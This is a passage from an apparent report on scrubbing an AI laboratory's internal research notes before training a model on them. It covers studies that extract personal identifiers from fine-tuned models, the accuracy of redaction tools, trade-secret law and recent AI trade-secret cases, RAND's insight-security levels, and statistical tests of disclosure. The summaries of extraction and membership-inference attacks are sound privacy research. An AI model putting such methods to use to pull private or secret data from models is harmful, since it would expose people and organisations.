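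In *R.R.* ("Recollect and Rank"), Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could recover in this situation. They fine-tuned four small open models on unredacted court rulings, company emails and a third dataset containing personal details, then tried to restore the masked identifiers in redacted copies of the same texts. The attacker's first choice was correct for 11% to 33% of the masks, depending on the model and dataset. On the third dataset the average was about 26%, roughly twice the success rate of earlier methods. Larger models generally leaked more.

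Furukawa and Oprea measured how much the redacted copy itself helps an attacker. They gave an attacker 50 guesses at the home city of each person in a medical training set. Fine-tuning the model on the unredacted data raised the success rate from 11.1% to 15.7% when the attacker knew only the person's name, and from 8.0% to 22.6% when the attacker had the redacted training record.

Meng and colleagues conclude that "scrubbed training data is not safe", which is true of a redacted file if a model trained on the original is also available. Their experiment doesn't show that a model trained only on redacted text will reveal what was under the masks. Such a model can't have memorised the masked words from the redacted text it was fine-tuned on. It can produce them only if it infers them from context or learned them from a copy that the scrubber missed or from earlier training.

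If an organisation redacts its files only after training a model on the raw versions, anyone who can query that model may be able to recover the redacted text.

### Models trained on redacted text

Lukas and colleagues ran one of the early trials that compared models trained with and without redaction. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a model that was already old at the time, on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Their scrubber combined two tools for recognising names and other identifiers, and it replaced everything they found with blank masks. The researchers then tried to draw personal identifiers out of each model:

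| Test | Unredacted text | Redacted text | Differential privacy, unredacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of identifiers extracted | 23% | 0% | 3% |
| Masked identifier guessed correctly | 18% | 0% | 1% |
| Correct identifier chosen from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% |
| Membership score | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Random guessing would pick the correct identifier from 100 candidates 1% of the time, so the model trained on redacted text gave the attacker no measurable help. This result makes sense because a model can't memorise words that weren't in its training data.

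The zeros in the table show only that the attack extracted no identifiers that the recognition tools could detect. Lukas and colleagues used the same tools to scrub the training text and to look for leaks in the models' output. If the tools missed a surname in a ruling, it would stay in the training text, and the tools would probably miss it again when a model reproduced it.

The membership score measures how well an attacker can tell whether a sentence was in the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model trained on redacted text scored 0.82, so an attacker could still tell fairly well which sentences it had trained on. Redaction removed the names but left the rest of each sentence for the model to learn. A scrubber that masks "Priya Raman" can therefore still expose a technique, because it can leave the description of how she fixed the run intact.

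Redaction also made the model worse at predicting text. Lukas and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 9 is about the same uncertainty as a choice among nine equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 9 for the model trained on unredacted text and 16 for the one trained on redacted text. When the researchers masked the identifiers generated by the model trained on unredacted text, its perplexity was 14. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the missing identifiers, with a smaller loss on everything else.

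Furukawa and Oprea ran a more recent trial with a task closer to office work. They extended medical and legal questions from Reddit into longer conversations with invented personal details. In the added turns, the user might ask for a draft email to a doctor or for nearby hospitals from a list in the prompt. The researchers used Presidio to replace the identifiers it found with type labels, then fine-tuned one model on the unredacted conversations and another on the redacted ones.

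The two models performed almost equally well on general measures. Scrubbing raised perplexity from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal data, and the answers stayed nearly as close in meaning to the reference answers.

The difference was much larger on turns that required personal details. The model trained on the original text never left a placeholder such as "PERSON" in its answer, while the model trained on scrubbed text avoided them on only 64.3% of the medical turns and 84.8% of the legal ones. It had evidently learned to write labels where its training text had them. These placeholders make answers less useful, for example when a user supplies a doctor's name and gets back an email addressed to "PERSON".

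Even these percentages may overstate the scrubbed model's performance, because an answer without placeholders can still contain the wrong name or address. Using realistic substitutes instead of placeholders should reduce the problem, since the model would see ordinary names in its training text. A developer could also exclude placeholders from the training loss, so that the model reads them but isn't trained to write them. The trial didn't test either approach.

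It did measure how accurately Presidio had scrubbed the text. Presidio masked email addresses with perfect precision and recall, but it masked only 62% of locations and left 38% in the text. The mask had the correct label for 53% of locations. Furukawa and Oprea describe nearly half of locations as unmasked, but that includes some masked under a different label.

Presidio also removed a lot of harmless material. It found every date of birth, but only 13% of the spans it labelled as dates were correct. The others included postcodes and quantities of medication, which it mislabelled because of their format. It sometimes replaced the names of hospitals and law firms with "PERSON" or "DATE_TIME". The training text would therefore still include some home addresses that should have been removed, and would lack some doses that the model needs.

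### Removing some identifiers can expose others

When a scrubber misses an identifier, removing the ones around it can make the missed one easier to extract. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it. The addresses came from Enron, an American energy company whose internal email became public after it collapsed. The researchers gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded every training address it produced.

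They then deleted those addresses from the training text and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it responded to the same prompts with others that the first model had not produced. The researchers had to repeat the cycle four times before the prompts yielded no more addresses.

Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs could have caused this, so Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the unchanged data. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these five did. The first model could already predict the newly exposed addresses fairly easily, so the deletions were enough to make them extractable.

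Having more addresses in the training text still increased leakage overall. When the researchers sampled the models' output more randomly, a model trained on all the addresses produced 283 of them, and one trained on half produced 57. Adding addresses also increased the extraction of those already in the text, by up to about 7.5 times. The experiments support removing as many identifiers as possible, but an organisation can't assume that those it missed are safe because an earlier model didn't output them. It has to test for leaks again after each round of scrubbing and retraining.

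Names left elsewhere in the corpus can also contribute to leaks. Borkar and colleagues found 177 email addresses that the model began to produce only after further training on other text. When they removed the passages containing names from those addresses and repeated that training, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. A scrubber that removes "priya.raman@" from one file but leaves "Priya" or "Raman" in many others might therefore protect any copies of the address it missed less well than its recall suggests.

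These results come mainly from a small, old model and cover only email addresses. Borkar and colleagues deleted the addresses, so masking them or using substitutes could have a different effect.

### When the numbers are the content

Redaction hurts a model's performance more when the task depends on the masked words. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a small language model, on original and redacted versions of several datasets. Its accuracy in judging whether a film review was positive stayed at 93.7%, since a reviewer's opinion rarely depends on a name or date. On questions answered with phrases from a passage, its F1 score fell from 74.9% to 57.7%, because those phrases are often names, places or dates.

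They also gave redacted problems to larger models without any further training. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy when they masked every category of identifier and when they masked only some:

| Task | Original | All categories masked | Fewer categories masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems | 96.9% | 44.6% | 90.1% (names, places, organisations) |
| Passages that require counting or calculation | 92.1% | 54.2% | 79.3% (names, places, organisations) |
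| Questions about dates | 92.8% | 40.6% | 86.3% (names) |

The full list of categories also included dates, times and sensitive codes such as card numbers. Most of the loss on the arithmetic problems therefore came from masking dates, times and other numbers, while masking names mattered much less. The test shows that a model can't solve a problem when the figures it needs are missing, but it doesn't show that training on redacted text makes a model bad at arithmetic.

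Research text resembles the arithmetic problems more than the film reviews, because the settings and results in an experiment log are usually numbers. If a scrubber masked every number in the research note, it would read "Raising the code share from [NUMBER] to [NUMBER] fixed the spike". A model could learn that such notes contain numbers, but not how large a change was needed. Across thousands of notes, it would miss the relationship between settings and outcomes, and learning that relationship is probably the main reason to train on the notes.

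An ordinary scrubber could cause some of this damage by accident. Software that mistakes medication quantities for birth dates could easily make the same error with step counts, run numbers or batch sizes. In the research note, it might also mask "March", the only clue to which schedule had failed.

Masking the numbers wouldn't fully protect the technique either. The redacted sentence still reveals that the laboratory had an unstable run and that more code in the data mixture fixed it. A competitor could find a suitable share of code with a few experiments. Masking the numbers would also leave the final clause, about the schedule that did not help, unchanged.

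An organisation can compromise between keeping a number and masking it. An approximate description, such as "Raising the code share by about half fixed the spike", preserves the direction and rough size of the change but gives a competitor a good starting point. The organisation could instead mask only the values that belong to an unpublished recipe and leave in the step counts, dates and published settings. This would preserve most of what makes the log useful to the model, but the scrubber would have to distinguish sensitive values like 19% from non-sensitive ones like 48k.

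## When a research detail counts as a trade secret

Trade-secret law defines which information a company can sue others for taking. The definition is short, and American and European law largely agree on it. It could serve as a rule for separating sensitive values from harmless ones, but applying it to one line of a research note requires facts that the line doesn't contain, such as what competitors already know and who could open the file.

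### The legal definition

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. The definition it relies on, in section 1839(3) of title 18 of the US Code (published on GovInfo), begins with "all forms and types" of business, scientific, technical and engineering information, and its examples include methods, techniques, processes and code. A data mixture or a training schedule easily fits that description. The European Union's equivalent is Directive 2016/943, which member states have written into their national laws.

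Under both laws, information is a trade secret only if it meets three conditions:

| Condition | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it by proper means | People who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily access it |
| Valuable because secret | It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret | It has commercial value because it is secret |
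| Guarded | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret |

The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and eight other western states, divides the American definition into the same three elements.

Under both laws, whether a detail is secret depends on what people in the field know. If every engineer who trains large models knows a fix, it isn't secret, even if the public has never heard of it. A competitor may also legally work out a fix through its own experiments or by studying a product it has bought.

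### The 19% code share

The 19% code share that fixed the unstable run in the invented note isn't secret if another laboratory has published it. If nobody has, a court would still ask how easily a rival could find it. Suppose a rival tries five code shares between 10% and 30%. If a small $2,000 test run reproduces the instability, the search costs $10,000, and the fix looks readily ascertainable. If the instability appears only in full-size runs at $1 million each, the search costs $5 million, and the same 19% could be a secret. These prices are made up, and neither law sets a threshold.

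The number must also be valuable because rivals don't know it. It may work only with the laboratory's own data, definition of "code" and model size, and would then be of little use to anyone else. The broader finding, that more code can stabilise a training run, would help more rivals, but they are also more likely to know it already.

The laboratory's claim that it guarded the number would be stronger if it limited the log to the training team and had staff sign confidentiality agreements, and weaker if it left the note in a channel open to contractors who had signed nothing. The law requires only reasonable measures, so one lapse would not necessarily defeat the claim.

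### The failed schedule

The note's last clause, about the schedule the team tried in March without success, is an example of what lawyers call negative know-how. According to the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, negative know-how can qualify as a trade secret because lengthy and expensive research showing that a process won't work could be very valuable to a competitor.

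A failed schedule easily meets the secrecy condition if the laboratory has never published it. Knowing that it failed is valuable if it saves a rival weeks of trying the same schedule, but not if any expert would have rejected the schedule as implausible.

Proving that a rival used the information is harder. A rival that copies the code share has 19% in a configuration file, but avoiding the failed schedule looks the same as never having thought of it. A strict rule could also be unfair to researchers who change jobs, because they can't forget that the schedule failed and the rule would push them to repeat a useless experiment for the new employer. One failure is therefore probably a weak basis for a lawsuit, although a copied file listing hundreds of failures would be a stronger one.

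### Combinations, general skill and publication

A trade secret can consist entirely of public parts. The American definition includes "compilations", and the European one depends on whether people in the field know the information as a whole or in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components". A training recipe might combine a public web archive, a published method of removing duplicates, a well-known optimiser and a common schedule. If nobody else knows that these work unusually well together in certain proportions, the combination can be a trade secret.

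A company could abuse this rule by listing a dozen ordinary ingredients and calling the list unique. The rule also makes scrubbing harder, because the recipe may be spread over 30 notes that each mention one ingredient, so no single note contains the secret. Indirect identifiers are hard to scrub for the same reason.

The law also separates what an employee knows about the employer's business from what the employee has become good at. The Ninth Circuit instruction says that facts an employee learns at work can be trade secrets even if the employee only memorised them, but it treats personal skills differently. The EU directive likewise says it doesn't restrict the use of experience and skills that employees honestly gain in the normal course of their work. Raman's habit of checking the data mixture when the loss spikes is a skill, while the 19% is a fact. "More code tends to calm a spike"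 falls somewhere between the two, and lawyers could disagree about how to classify it.

The distinction between facts and skill is useful for scrubbing, in principle. A laboratory that trains a model on its research notes mostly wants the model to learn the skill, so the laboratory could try to remove the facts and keep the reasoning around them. But people learn research skill largely by seeing many facts, and a model probably does too.

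A detail can also stop being a trade secret without any mistake by its owner. If a university group independently finds the 19% fix and publishes it, the number becomes generally known, and the laboratory loses its protection even though its files never leaked. The note's status therefore depends on when someone checks it. An internal corpus may span several years, and many details that were secret when staff wrote them down will since have appeared in papers. Their original labels will be wrong unless someone updates them.

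### Identifying the secret in court

A company that sues over a trade secret must describe the secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the trade and the special knowledge of skilled people, according to IPWatchdog's *Beyond State Law* (2025). Without such a description, a defendant can't show that the information was already public or that the defendant developed it independently. The company could also wait to see the defendant's files and then redefine its secret to match them.

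But demanding a precise description too early can be unfair to the claimant, who may not yet know what the defendant took. Skadden's *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit called the choice of when to require a description, and in how much detail, a "delicate problem". Unlike the federal statute, California law requires the claimant to identify the secret with "reasonable particularity" before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

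The court examined the difference in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech*, a dispute between two DNA sequencing companies. Quintara sued under the federal statute, but the trial judge ordered it to describe its secrets before discovery. Quintara did so and later added detail, but Ruifeng still objected. The judge acknowledged that state procedure didn't govern the case but applied California's standard anyway, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Apply California's Reasonable Particularity Requirement*. He struck out nine of the 11 secrets, and Quintara lost at trial.

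In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed the order that had removed the nine secrets. It treated whether a secret is adequately described under the federal statute as a question of fact, which courts usually decide after the parties have exchanged evidence. IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Says District Court Abused Its Discretion* (2025) quotes the court's view that a federal claim "will rarely be dismissible as a discovery sanction" in such a situation. In *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California*, White & Case expects the ruling to make federal cases easier to bring and maintain in California, where many AI companies are based. Skadden points out that trial judges can still manage when and how the parties disclose their secrets.

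The ruling changes when a claimant must describe a secret precisely, but the claimant must still do so eventually. "Our data mixture" would be too vague for the invented laboratory. A usable description might specify a 19% share of code, define what counts as code, and explain which kind of instability the change prevents in which models. Lawyers and expert witnesses can spend months writing such a description for one dispute. Before it could begin, a scrubber would need a similar description of every technique in the corpus, including those nobody has yet thought of as secrets.

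### Two cases over AI secrets

Even if a detail is a trade secret, a rival that hires someone who knows it hasn't necessarily broken the law. Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, said that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets". In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports that she found xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the employees to steal anything or that the employees used stolen secrets after joining.

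xAI tried again with a claim that OpenAI had persuaded a job candidate to steal secrets. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June 2026. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, as MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) reports, so xAI can't file an amended complaint. Both rulings turned on OpenAI's conduct, so they offer little guidance on which of xAI's details were secret. They do suggest that a laboratory can't count on a lawsuit to recover what its researchers carry away in their heads.

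Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, had copied files about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, including chip designs. At the start of his criminal trial, his lawyer argued that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that the prosecution was turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury rejected that argument and in January 2026 convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which also requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

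The evidence of that intention included Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote about helping China reach an international level of computing power, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence insufficient and overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August, but he upheld those for trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gave 1 September as the sentencing date and a maximum of ten years in prison for each remaining count. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's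 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case shows that an AI company's technical documents can meet the definition of a trade secret even when the defence contests it. It is much weaker evidence about a detail as small as the 19% code share. Ding took thousands of pages, and a jury can more easily see the value of chip designs than of a percentage in a chat message.

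### RAND's account of algorithmic insights

Security specialists instead start by asking how much damage a leak would do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, studies how AI companies could protect their techniques. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. These include data strategies, training methods, ways of improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it more cheaply. The definition excludes model weights, raw datasets and public knowledge of machine learning, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

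Insights are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep a model's weights on a few secured servers, but an insight may exist in code, design documents, chat logs, slides and several people's memories at once. Even an important insight is often small enough to explain in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, including six they added to an earlier RAND list of ways to steal weights. One of the six is drawing out information in friendly conversation, which works partly because researchers may not know which details their employer considers protected. Their report relies heavily on the judgement of 20 experts, so it is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how often each kind of theft occurs.

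How much an insight is worth also depends on how soon rivals will find it or make it obsolete. The report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If a technique saves a share s of the computing power, it is roughly equivalent to

8 × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

months of average progress. A saving of 10% is worth about five weeks by this measure, and a saving of 50% is worth eight months. The calculation is crude, because it assumes that a rival advances at the historical average, but it suggests that many small improvements in an old experiment log no longer need protection.

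The report describes five levels of security, each intended to stop a more capable attacker. Several of the measures concern documents and internal models:

- From level 2, staff should review any use of insight-bearing documents for training. They should restrict the resulting model to the same security boundary as the documents and limit what its outputs could give away outside that boundary.
- From level 3, documents carry formal sensitivity labels, and the file system enforces rules based on them. The company divides its insights into compartments with code names and monitors what passes between them.
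- From level 4, staff working with sensitive insights can't use AI coding assistants hosted by outside companies. The company also plants slightly altered versions of training recipes, so that it can trace a leak by the version that turns up.

Unless the laboratory kept the altered recipes out of its training corpus, a model could learn false settings from them. The report doesn't discuss this problem.

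An example in the report resembles the invented note. Dr Chen, who works on training data at a fictional company, wants to know how the data mix affects the efficiency of a secret training recipe. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team that owns the recipe gives her only a summary of how its efficiency varies with the data mix. This is a sensible way to protect the recipe's other settings, but the same summary would reveal the finding in Raman's note, where the effect of the data mix is itself the secret. The report leaves each organisation to decide which insights are sensitive, so it gives no procedure for spotting such a case.

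### Where the security and legal tests disagree

For a security team, the practical test is whether a detail would help a rival build better AI systems. That often gives a different answer from the law:

| Detail | Would it help a rival build better AI? | Is it a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| The 19% fix, in a log that only the training team can read | Yes | Probably, if rivals don't know it and can't easily find it |
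| The same fix, after a researcher explained it at a public conference that some rivals missed | Yes, those rivals | Probably not |
| The habit of checking the data mixture when the loss spikes | Yes, an inexperienced one | No, because it is general skill |
| The confidential price the laboratory pays for cloud computing | No | Probably |

The conference talk makes the fix available to anyone in the field, so the laboratory would have trouble calling it secret. A rival that missed the talk would still benefit if a model repeated the fix. The laboratory has a stronger claim to secrecy for the cloud price, which has economic value because a competitor could use it in negotiations, even though it wouldn't improve anyone's model.

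If a laboratory scrubs documents to stop a model from helping rivals, the security test fits better than the legal test, because a leak does the same damage whether or not the owner could sue. But used alone, the security test would remove far too much, since almost any competent research note would help somebody. The legal test is narrower and requires a laboratory to check what is already public. It would still miss details that the laboratory had guarded badly, which may be the ones most likely to leak.

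### Training on a secret and the duty to guard it

If a laboratory trains a model on its own secrets, a future defendant could argue that the laboratory didn't guard them. None of the three cases above settled this question, and there are good arguments on both sides.

A laboratory can argue that training an internal model on a trade secret doesn't end the secret's legal protection. The statute protects information regardless of "whether or how" its owner has stored it. A company doesn't lose a secret by telling employees who need it and have agreed to keep it confidential, and a model that only those employees can use doesn't reveal it to anyone else. The weights may even be a safer place for the secret than the original notes, because the company can keep them on a few servers. The law also requires only reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so the mere possibility that someone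 could extract it from the model shouldn't end its protection.

The opposing argument is that training a model on secrets can undo the company's restrictions on who sees them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant trained on an entire codebase can reveal parts of it to employees who don't have access to those parts. If Dr Chen's company trained a general assistant on the secret recipe, she could ask it for the details the recipe's owners had withheld, and the company couldn't easily remove the recipe from the model. A defendant could add that memorisation is a well-documented risk and that RAND places controls on such training at its second-lowest level, where it considers the burden on a company small. RAND says its levels aren't a compliance standard, but a lawyer could still cite them as evidence of what careful companies do.

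The laboratory's position is much weaker if outsiders can use the model. A customer who asks an ordinary question and gets the 19% fix in the answer seems to have learned it by proper means. Someone who extracts it with a deliberate attack looks more like a thief, although they might reply that they were studying a public product, which the law generally allows. The laboratory could point to terms of use that forbid extraction, but it would have to explain why it put the secret in a public product.

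Training a model on the documents probably does little harm to a trade secret claim if the model's users could already read them, and more harm as access widens. Scrubbing the documents first would help show that the laboratory took care to protect its secrets, even if some details got through. A laboratory that removed names and credentials but did not try to remove techniques would have a harder time showing this, because the removals would show it knew the training text could leak.

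## Recognising a technique in ordinary research text

A laboratory would need a rule for finding techniques in chat, notes and configuration files before it could remove them as it does credentials and names. The legal elements of a trade secret and RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight describe what deserves protection, but a program can't use either to decide which words to mark. Trying simpler rules on a few short texts shows why.

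### Eight snippets

The following snippets come from the same imaginary laboratory as the note about training run 14. The learning rate ("lr") controls how much each training step changes a model's weights. Adam is a common training algorithm with a usual default learning rate of 0.001. A warm-up raises the rate gradually at the start of a run. Checkpoints are saved copies of a model. LoRA is a published method of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of added weights.

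| Type | Text | Technique to protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Default learning rate | "Small model, Adam, lr 0.001." | No |
| Unusual learning rate | "Adam at lr 0.02 is stable with the new warm-up." | Yes |
| Configuration file | 120 lines copied from a public project, except that `doc_order: random` is now `doc_order: hardest_last` | Yes |
| Failed approach | "Averaging the checkpoints was a dead end." | Yes |
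| Benchmark score | "We're at 71.3 on the maths set." | No |
| Project name | "Atlas sync moves to Thursday." | No |
| Reason for a choice | "Code stays out of the early phase because it hurts long arguments later." | Yes |
| Published method | "Fine-tuning uses LoRA, as in our last paper." | No |

The answers in the last column depend on assumptions about facts outside the text. For the four techniques, the assumptions are that nobody else has published them and that rivals would gain from them. For LoRA, the assumption is that the laboratory's paper disclosed the method. The score and the project name may be confidential for other reasons, such as an upcoming product launch, but a rival could not learn how to do anything from either.

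### Four candidate rules

A laboratory might try a list of project names, a mask on every number, a comparison with public papers and code, or the question of whether a rival would change a training run on learning the detail. Their results on the eight snippets would be roughly as follows:

| Snippet | Protect? | Project names | All numbers | Absent from public sources | Rival would change a run |
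|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default learning rate | No | – | Flag | – | – |
| Unusual learning rate | Yes | – | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Configuration file | Yes | – | Wrong lines | Flag | Flag |
| Failed approach | Yes | – | – | Flag | Flag |
| Benchmark score | No | – | Flag | Flag | Unclear |
| Project name | No | Flag | – | Flag | – |
| Reason for a choice | Yes | – | – | Flag | Flag |
| Published method | No | – | – | – | – |

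Searching for the listed project names finds none of the techniques. It flags "Atlas", and removing that word from the sentence about Thursday hides which meeting moved. A laboratory could give every important technique a code name and list those too, but people in a chat channel write "the new warm-up" and expect colleagues to know what they mean. Names are more useful for finding whole documents to exclude.

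Masking numbers hides one technique in four, but it also hides the default learning rate and the benchmark score. In the configuration file, it does almost the opposite of what the laboratory wants, because it masks every number already in the public file and leaves the changed line, which has no digits. Like the note about run 14, the masked sentence about the unusual learning rate still contains a clue, in this case the warm-up.

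The comparison with public sources catches all four techniques, and it works best on the configuration file. The public original exists, so a standard file-comparison program can isolate the single changed line. The other snippets have no original, so the result depends on what counts as a match. The number 0.02 appears in plenty of public training code because other algorithms often use rates that large. A search for the number alone would clear the snippet, so the rule has to look for 0.02 together with Adam and a similar model. A rule that requires identical wording would flag even the default learning rate, because nobody has published the exact sentence "Small model, Adam, lr 0.001."

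A larger weakness of the rule that flags remarks absent from public sources is that most internal text is absent from them and worthless to a rival. The rule flags a remark about a Thursday meeting as well as one about an unusual learning rate, because neither appears in public. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 remarks, 100 of which describe a technique, and the rule flags all 100 along with half of the others. It then raises 4,950 false alarms, and its precision is 100/5,050, or about 2%. Remarks about failures are a particular problem because researchers seldom publish them, so the rule flags nearly every one, including those about failures that any expert would have predicted.

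The comparison also needs a private, current copy of the public literature. If staff typed "hardest_last document order" into a web search engine, they would reveal the phrase to the company that runs it.

Asking whether a rival would change a run gives the best answers in the table. This test marks the meeting and the default learning rate as safe and flags the design reason, even though that sentence has no numbers, names or unusual words. The benchmark score is unclear because a rival who learns that 71.3 is possible might work harder, even without knowing how to reach it. But the test mostly restates what the laboratory wants to know. To apply it to the configuration file, someone has to know that random order is normal, guess that the new order helps, and judge whether it would help with another company's data. The answer also depends on the rival, since a start-up might learn a lot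 from a remark that a leading laboratory would find obvious.

A practical system could first use the comparison with public sources to discard what is already known, then apply the question about rivals to the rest. The second step would still need a human or machine judge that understands the research.

### Measuring what the remaining words disclose

A different approach starts with a concept already chosen for protection and looks for the words that reveal it. *C-sanitized* (Sánchez and Batet, 2014) defines a document as C-sanitized, for a set C of protected concepts, if it contains no term or group of terms from which a reader with all the relevant background knowledge could unambiguously infer a concept in C. For example, a medical record that omits "HIV" but names a drug that doctors prescribe only for HIV would not meet this standard.

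To turn the definition into a test, Sánchez and Batet used word counts from a large collection of documents as a stand-in for background knowledge. If p(c) is the share of documents that mention the concept c, its information content is

IC(c) = −log₂ p(c),

so rare concepts carry more information than common ones. The link between c and another term t is their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(c; t) = log₂ [ p(c, t) / (p(c) × p(t)) ],

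where p(c, t) is the share of documents that mention both. PMI is zero if the two terms occur together as often as chance predicts. If every document that mentions t also mentions c, then p(c, t) = p(t), the fraction reduces to 1/p(c), and PMI equals IC(c). The model treats this as full disclosure, because anyone who sees t can conclude c. A stricter version flags a term when

PMI(c; t) ≥ IC(c)/α,

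where α is a number the user sets at 1 or more. With α = 2, a term fails if it reveals half of the concept's information.

Suppose the laboratory wants to hide its use of distillation, a public technique that trains one model to copy another's outputs. The scrubber has removed the word "distillation" from a note but left "soft labels", "teacher" and "logits" (the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities). If 1,024 pages in an invented collection of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) web pages mention distillation, the proportion is p(c) = 2⁻¹⁰ and the information content is IC(c) = 10 bits.

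| Remaining text | Pages with it | Of these, pages that mention distillation | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "soft labels" | 64 | 32 | 9 bits |
| "teacher" | 8,192 | 128 | 4 bits |
| "logits" | 1,024 | 16 | 4 bits |
| "teacher" and "logits" together | 8 | 8 | 10 bits |

For "soft labels", the fraction inside the logarithm is (32 × 2²⁰)/(1,024 × 64) = 512, and log₂ 512 = 9. With α = 1, the threshold is 10 bits, so each term passes on its own, but "teacher" and "logits" together fully reveal the secret. With α = 2, the threshold falls to 5 bits, so "soft labels" fails too.

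Checking every group of terms is impractical, since a note with 30 different terms has more than a billion possible groups. So the program that Sánchez and Batet tested checked terms one at a time and used a stricter α to make up for the groups it skipped. In the example, α would have to rise to 2.5 for the program to catch "teacher" and "logits" separately. When a term failed, the program looked for a more general word that passed, such as "disease" in place of "AIDS".

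They compared the program with one human expert on six Wikipedia articles, including those on HIV, Los Angeles and Catholicism, using hit counts from the search engine Bing. With α = 1, recall was only 4% to 17%. With α = 2, the stricter setting, recall rose to 80% to 100%, and precision was 57% to 88%. At that setting, by the researchers' own measure, the HIV article kept 18% of its information when the program deleted the flagged terms and 61% when it generalised them. Encyclopaedia articles stay closely on one subject, so results on a rambling chat log could be quite different.

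### Why the statistics fail for a new technique

The distillation example works because thousands of people have written about distillation. Suppose the protected concept is instead the laboratory's practice of putting the hardest documents last, which no public page mentions. Then p(c) = 0, the concept's information content is infinite, and every term's PMI with it is the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined.

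A single public page would hardly help. If one page out of N mentions the concept, and a term on that page appears on n pages in total, the formula gives

PMI = log₂(N/n).

The score then depends only on how rare the term is. The surname of the page's author gets the maximum score if it appears nowhere else, as though it fully disclosed the technique. A common word such as "order" gets a low score even if it is essential to the explanation.

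Sánchez and Batet use the web because it is much larger than hand-labelled collections, which have too little data on newly coined terms. This helps with a new electronic device, which people discuss online as soon as it goes on sale, but not with a secret technique, which is secret partly because nobody discusses it publicly. The method also requires someone to name the concept first, and a research log may contain techniques that nobody has named.

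A laboratory could count words in its own files instead. This would show which terms its staff use around a technique and could help find more documents about it. But it would measure what an insider can infer, and insiders immediately understand phrases, such as "the March schedule", that mean nothing to an outsider.

Language models can be used to test disclosure without page counts. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with *C-sanitized*, used a model to write several replacements for each sensitive span, from specific to vague. The model then tried to guess the original from each replacement and the surrounding text, and the system kept the most informative replacement for which the guess failed. On a text anonymisation benchmark, this raised the risk of re-identification by less than one percentage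 point compared with deleting the spans.

The same test could help a laboratory choose between "19%", "about a fifth" and "a larger share" once it has decided to protect the number, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to protect it. The system relies on another tool to find the sensitive spans, and the benchmark covers only personal information. Using a model's guesses to detect secrecy would also bring back the problem with the comparison rule, because a model can't guess that the Atlas meeting moved to Thursday either.

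### Redaction by written policy

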